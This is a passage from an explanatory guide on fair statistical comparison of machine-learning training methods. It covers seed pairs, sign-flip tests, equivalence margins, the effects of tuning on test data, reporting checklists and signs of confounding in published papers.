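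The table shows how the number of pairs affects the interval and the smallest possible p-value. The last column uses the running case, where a pair takes five units of compute.

| Matched pairs | Half-width of the 95% interval (in standard deviations of the differences) | Smallest p-value from a sign-flip test | Compute (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.25 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.063 | 25 |
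| 6 | 1.05 | 0.031 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.002 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.000002 | 100 |

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) recommends claiming an improvement only if a bootstrap interval lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives p below 0.05. Du tested this rule with three seeds on small changes to image and text classifiers, and no experiment met both conditions. In one case, the new version gained 1.03 points on average and an unpaired t-test gave p = 0.003, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24.

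Du presents this as useful caution, but with three seeds the rule would also reject a gain of 30 points. His experiments also don't show how often the rule raises false alarms, because he tested that by comparing a model with an identical copy using the same seeds, which made every difference exactly zero. The bootstrap intervals are too narrow as well, since the average of a resample can't fall outside the range of the three observed differences. For a symmetric distribution, that range contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

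A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two methods are equal. Under Knopov and Shvai's procedure, a researcher who wants to claim that they are equal for practical purposes chooses a margin before the experiment, the smallest difference that would matter, and then checks that the whole 90% interval lies within that margin of zero. In the worked example, the interval runs from −0.06 to +0.46. The team could say that the methods are within half a point of each other if it had fixed a margin of 0.5 points in advance, but it couldn't claim equivalence with a margin of 0.25.

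Knopov had earlier compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. Their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were within 0.006 of each other, and his margin for equivalence was 0.01. He and Shvai calculate that two runs per method had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would take about 12 runs each, though this estimate is rough because it relies on the spread of only four runs.

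The same kind of planning, applied to the worked example, gives about 17 pairs, or 85 units, for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero if the true gain is 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 0.274. But five differences give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Knopov and Shvai tested this kind of planning on 1,000 small networks that differed only in their seeds. They did five pilot runs per method, used the spread to plan the main experiment, and then ran it with new seeds. They aimed for an 80% success rate but achieved 60% and 66% at two margins. With a cautious upper estimate of the variance, they reached 78% and 80%, using about one and a half times as many runs. The same caution would raise the worked example from 17 pairs to about 38, or 190 units, nearly as much as both searches together. The team may reasonably decide that 0.2 points isn't worth the extra runs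 and publish the interval.

If the team runs more pairs, the simplest valid approach is to treat the first five as a pilot and leave them out of the final test. Adding seeds until the interval excludes zero would bias the result. The team should also check the individual scores to find failed runs. If 5% of a method's runs collapse, there is a 77% chance that a set of five runs will include no collapses.

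### When every method is tuned on the test set

Researchers often break the rule that test data should stay untouched during tuning. Fregonara and colleagues list well-known image and language models whose developers tuned on the same data they reported results on, partly because the official test labels were secret. In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues published a study of how much this kind of tuning matters when everyone does it.

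The experiments covered five data sets, with eight architectures each. The data sets were CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a simplified set of handwritten digits) and three language tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). Each architecture had 30 runs, each with a new split of the data. A run trained 30 random configurations, then selected the best one on validation data and, separately, the best one on test data. The experiments trained 36,000 models in total.

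The table gives averages over the eight architectures. Inflation is the extra test accuracy from choosing on the test data.

| Data set | Test examples per run | Inflation (points) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) | Models that moved up when only they were tuned on test data | Rank changes when all were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 2.18 | 3 of 8 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1 of 8 | None |
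| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 5 of 8 | None |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 1.34 | 5 of 8 | Two neighbors swapped |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 4 of 8 | Two neighbors swapped |

Absolute scores rose for every architecture on every data set, but the winner stayed the same on all five. The two swaps were between models only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, much less than the run-to-run variation. (Fregonara and colleagues write that no CIFAR-10 model changed rank even when it alone had the advantage, but their ranking shows one, which passed a rival 0.03 points ahead.)

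The rankings held because tuning on the test data raised all the scores by similar amounts. Those similar increases depend on every model getting the same 30 trials, so they might not occur in the running example, where one method gets 100 trials and the other gets 25.

The stable rankings are also averages over 30 runs, whereas most papers report one search, which corresponds to a single run. Within a single run, tuning on test data instead of validation data reversed the order of between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of architectures, depending on the data set. Ordinary variation between runs was larger. Two runs that both tuned on validation data disagreed on 2.5 to 7.2 pairs.

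Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that random search exploits a test set only weakly. An adaptive search, or a person adjusting settings by hand after each result, might inflate the scores more. They also compared architectures, not training methods, and didn't test regression, where overfitting may be worse.

They don't recommend tuning on test data, and one of their checks shows why. They scored the selected CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images from the same source. The models chosen on test data averaged 86.12% and those chosen on validation data 86.16%, so the gain from choosing on test data had disappeared. A held-out test set is still necessary to measure a model's accuracy, or to compare it with models that others tuned on validation data. It also protects against comparisons in which only one competitor chose on test data, as happened in Zhang and Zhao's first comparison. The study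 is most useful for reading older leaderboards, where every entry had the same advantage.

In the table, inflation is mostly smaller where the test set is larger. On 2,047 data sets, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) finds that the effect of choosing a configuration on test data is just as strong on large data sets as on small ones. But it compares the best of several configurations on test data with one chosen at random, not with the best one on validation data. The measured effect therefore includes the ordinary benefit of tuning, which a larger test set doesn't remove.

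### What to report

Two sets of guidelines cover most of what a reader needs. Eimer and colleagues wrote theirs in December 2025 for COSEAL, a research network that studies how to choose and tune algorithms automatically. Lindauer and Hutter (2021), in *The NAS Best Practices Checklist*, cover neural architecture search, the automated design of networks. For a comparison of two training methods, the main items are:

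- The search space for each method, with ranges, sampling distributions and the reason for any difference between them.
- The number of trials for each method, including exploratory ones. In the paper behind the checklist, *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019), they call phrases like "We slightly tuned the hyperparameters" too vague to be useful.
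- Failed runs: how many crashed or diverged under each method, and how the team scored them.
- How the team chose the architectures, including any that came from another method's search.
- Scores at several budgets, not only the final one.
- All the seeds, for the search and the confirmation, with the score for each confirmation seed.
- Compute for the whole process, with the hardware and software versions. In the running case, reruns of the finalists (30 units) and five confirmation pairs (25) bring the total from 200 to 255.

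Publishing the code is as important as publishing the results. Lindauer and Hutter cite a 2020 study in which improvements to the training procedure on CIFAR-10 added 3 percentage points of accuracy, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1. Results from two papers that used different training code are therefore weak evidence about which method is better. Lindauer and Hutter advise releasing the code as it is, because researchers who plan to clean it up first often never release it.

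### Judging someone else's paper

When a paper leaves out some of this, the gaps suggest what to check. The symptoms in the table below don't prove that a result is wrong, and some are harmless. In the test-set study, for example, the best CIFAR-10 runs clustered at the longest training time allowed, and the best language-task runs at the most passes through the data allowed. Fregonara and colleagues argue that a wider range would help both ways of choosing equally, which is plausible because both were applied to the same trained models. But two training methods have separate trials, so one may gain much more than the other from a wider range.

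| Symptom in the text | Likely confounder | Extra run that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper gives the new method's trials but not the baseline's | The baseline had less tuning | Tune the baseline with the new method's budget, then rerun both winners with new seeds |
| The baseline's score comes from an earlier paper | Different training code, data processing or hardware | Train the baseline in the new method's code |
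| The architecture is "taken from the baseline" | The new method inherited tuning, or the architecture suits the baseline better | Give both methods equal new trials on that architecture, then run both on the best architectures from a full search with the new method |
| A best score without a budget | More trials, or a luckier winner | Repeat both searches at a stated equal budget, and rerun the winners with new seeds |
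| The best value lies at the edge of its range | The range was too narrow for that method | Widen the range and give both methods the same number of extra trials |
| Both methods use one learning rate | The rate suits one method better | Tune the learning rate separately for each |
| Equal time limits, but no measured times | One method ran past the limit or had more of the machine | Repeat the comparison with an external timer and the same hardware for each |
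| One to three seeds and no interval | Luck in the seeds | Run at least six matched pairs with new seeds, and more if the gap is small |
| "On par with the baseline" after a few runs | Too few runs to detect a difference that matters | Fix a margin, and run enough new seeds for the 90% interval to fit inside it |
| The same data for tuning and for the final scores | Scores that contain luck from the test set | Score the frozen models on new test data, with no retraining |
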